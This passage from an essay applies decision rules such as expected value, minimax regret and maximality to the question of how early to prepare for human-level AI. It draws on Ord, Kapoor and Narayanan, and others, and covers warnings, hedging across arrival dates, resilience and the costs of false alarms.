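To maximise expected value, she has to average over the range. If she thinks every value in it is equally likely, the average is 15.5% and doing nothing has an expected loss of 3.1 units, so she should prepare. If she instead treats equal ratios as equally likely, so that a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%, the average drops to 8.5%, and she should still prepare. If the only possible values were 1% and 30%, doing nothing would be better only if she were more than 86% sure of the 1%.

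Under a worst-case rule, she compares the largest expected loss from each option, which is 6 units for doing nothing and 1 for preparing, so she again chooses to prepare. A cruder version ignores probabilities and compares a loss of 20 with a loss of 1. Anyone who followed it would also prepare for a one-in-a-million chance, so it is a poor general guide.

Under minimax regret, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more an option costs than the best choice for someone who knew the true probability. If that probability is 1%, preparing costs 1 unit and doing nothing costs 0.2, so preparing has a regret of 0.8. If it is 30%, doing nothing costs 6 units and preparing costs 1, so doing nothing has a regret of 5. She therefore prepares. If she could buy part of the preparation for part of the benefit, she would buy about 86% of it, because her regret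 would then be the same at 1% as at 30%.

The rules agree here because the cost of preparing is small compared with the loss. The table uses the same range and the same loss of 20 units but varies the cost. It includes maximality, a rule that requires an option only if every probability in her range favours it.

| | Cost 0.1 | Cost 1 | Cost 4 | Cost 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | 35% |
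| Expected value, at 15.5% | prepare | prepare | do nothing | do nothing |
| Worst case | prepare | prepare | prepare | do nothing |
| Minimax regret | prepare | prepare | do nothing | do nothing |
| Maximality | prepare | either | either | do nothing |

Nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute about decision rules before taking a very cheap precaution or rejecting a very expensive one. The choice of rule matters for precautions between those extremes. Someone who cites a range of probabilities as a reason for doing nothing is probably relying on maximality, a rule that would equally allow them to prepare.

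### Waiting for a clearer view

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues against waiting for better evidence before preparing, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only blunt and hasty responses will be left.

How much this matters depends on how reliable the warning would be. Suppose that if AI arrives early, there is a probability s that a clear warning comes in time to prepare for 1 unit. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × (20 − 19s), so preparing now is better when

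p > 1 ÷ (20 − 19s).

If there is no chance of a timely warning, the threshold stays at the original 5%. It rises to 9.5% if a timely warning is 50% likely, and to 34% if it is 90% likely. Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance should therefore wait only if she is at least 79% sure of being warned in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have to act while they are still uncertain, because they may never get a clearer warning. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives historical examples. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first bomb was six years away. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about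 ten weeks later.

These examples show that a technology can arrive with little notice, but they don't show how often this happens. Szilard's case is even somewhat reassuring, because he recognised the danger six years ahead and the government used the time.

A contributor to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* gives a more general reason to expect little warning. The world looks much as it does now when a technology is close, and it can look the same when the technology is somewhat further off. Experts can point to specific technical hurdles only when the technology is very distant. If that is right, life is about as likely to seem normal if human-level AI is two years away as if it is ten years away. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, negotiations would then have to start before anyone could be confident that the treaty was needed.

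Better measurement could make waiting safer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes plans to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers accepted papers in a later round, governments would have a useful signal, probably early enough for measures that take months but too late for those that take years.

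### Spreading effort over early and late dates

Ord's mayor has a single figure, a 20% chance of an eruption, and ignores it. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the transcript of his July 2026 interview, Ord describes a harder case, in which some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year and others expect it to take ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted the time it could have spent building the earthworks. Ord thinks a minister who hears "we don't know" about AI has the same duty to plan for every date that experts find credible.

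If a government planned only for the American presidential term in which Kokotajlo's distribution makes AI most likely to arrive, it would run a 28% risk of AI arriving before the plan began and a 37% risk of AI arriving later, when the plan would no longer fit the circumstances. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies might lead the industry, today's export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its chips. Plans for late arrival should therefore depend less on the companies and politicians who are powerful now.

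Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when society would be least prepared. He thinks governments do far too little of this. By contrast, he worries that people who already work on AI safety may have stopped hedging against early arrival and started betting on it, though he admits he cannot see everything they are working on.

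Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. At those odds, a project that produces results only after five years keeps 80% of its value, so it needs to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate project to be the better choice. Slow projects can be many times better. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that about half of the people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it.

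*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also warns against avoiding such projects for fear of feeling foolish if AI makes them obsolete. A formal minimax-regret rule would avoid this mistake because it also counts the regret of giving up a valuable project that AI would not have made obsolete.

A commenter on the essay agreed with much of it but thought that most people in the field should still focus on early arrival. The commenter argued that few people are working on the problem now, so each can make more difference. Early arrival would also be more dangerous, and it would be easier to plan for because the world would still resemble the present one. The commenter added that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

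Part of this disagreement is about probability, since the commenter gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. Suppose that each doubling of the effort spent on a scenario adds the same benefit, and that this benefit is three times as large if AI arrives early. Effort should then be divided in proportion to each scenario's probability multiplied by its benefit. At Ord's 20%, the weights are 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late, so 43% of the effort should go to early arrival. At 50%, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the share is 75%. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts concern different events, but it shows how people who agree about the value of preparing for early arrival can still disagree about whether most of the field should do it.

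The claim that early work remains useful is harder to assess. Another reader objected that AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify building advanced systems themselves, which could do lasting harm if AI would otherwise have come late. This is a serious objection to building such systems, but it hardly applies to other early work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour.

Ord wants people to specialise and does not ask every individual to hedge. He sees a danger in everyone making the same bet, so he wants those who can achieve something this year to do so, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade to do that instead.

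### Preparing without a date

Kapoor and colleagues would rely much less on dates. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour a broad range of defences. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is only one of these. They consider resilience the most neglected and want to make it central.

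*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes resilience as a way for institutions to adapt to effects nobody can foresee. It uses Kokotajlo's 2021 story as evidence, because he has conceded that the story's predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. A government that knew the correct date would therefore still be unsure what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025.

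Preparation that is also useful if AI arrives late can be justified at a lower probability of early arrival. Suppose it costs 1 unit, avoids a loss of 20 units if AI arrives early, and brings a benefit of 0.6 units if it does not. The probability needed to justify preparing drops from 5% without the late benefit to about 2% with it. If the late benefit is 1 unit or more, preparing is worthwhile however unlikely early arrival is. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker uses human-level AI or ordinary software.

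Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They want to ask how trials could become faster, whereas many people end the discussion at the delay. Any progress on speeding up trials would help patients even if AI stalled.

Resilience is attracting money and attention. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" and that British searches for "AI resilience" have risen 4,500% in a year.

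*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, suggests that the view of AI as a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. That motive would not make the view false, but resilience helps a society recover only from harms it survives, and would do little against AI that had taken control. Many of the reforms would also take years, so the probability of human-level AI arriving early still affects how quickly a government should start and what else it should pay for.

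### What a false alarm costs

Acting on an early date that proves wrong can do harm beyond the effort of preparing. People may give up long projects that would have succeeded, or compromise their principles to win over politicians who will soon be out of office. Others may then ignore their next warning. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard of *AI 2027* and so many newspapers presented it as a firm prediction.

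These costs belong in the calculation. If a false alarm costs a further 2 units in lost credibility, preparing is worthwhile only when

20 × p > 1 + 2 × (1 − p),

which raises the threshold from 5% to about 14%.

Much of the extra harm comes from how people announce the danger. A town can write an evacuation plan without announcing that the volcano will erupt next year. When a reader asked how to explain timelines to the public, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out human-level AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. People who say this will still be credible in 2031 if it hasn't arrived, but those who named 2027 may not be. Officials who promise that nothing will happen before 2040 also risk their credibility, and if they are wrong, the public will be unprepared.

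### When to set an early date aside

Many decisions are the same whether human-level AI arrives early or late. A café owner whose new oven will pay for itself in eighteen months can ignore the question. Other people have no useful way to prepare, or can safely prepare later. An office worker considering a three-month course can wait for clearer signs that her job is changing, provided the course will still have places.

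A researcher with a rare opportunity that will take ten years can also leave preparing for early dates to colleagues, as long as some colleagues are doing it.

The hardest cases involve expensive measures, where it can be reasonable to take an early date seriously and still not act on it. An official who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years should vote against a measure that costs 7 units to avoid a loss of 20 if it does, because the expected loss is only 2 units. The same official should vote for a measure that avoids the same loss for 1 unit.
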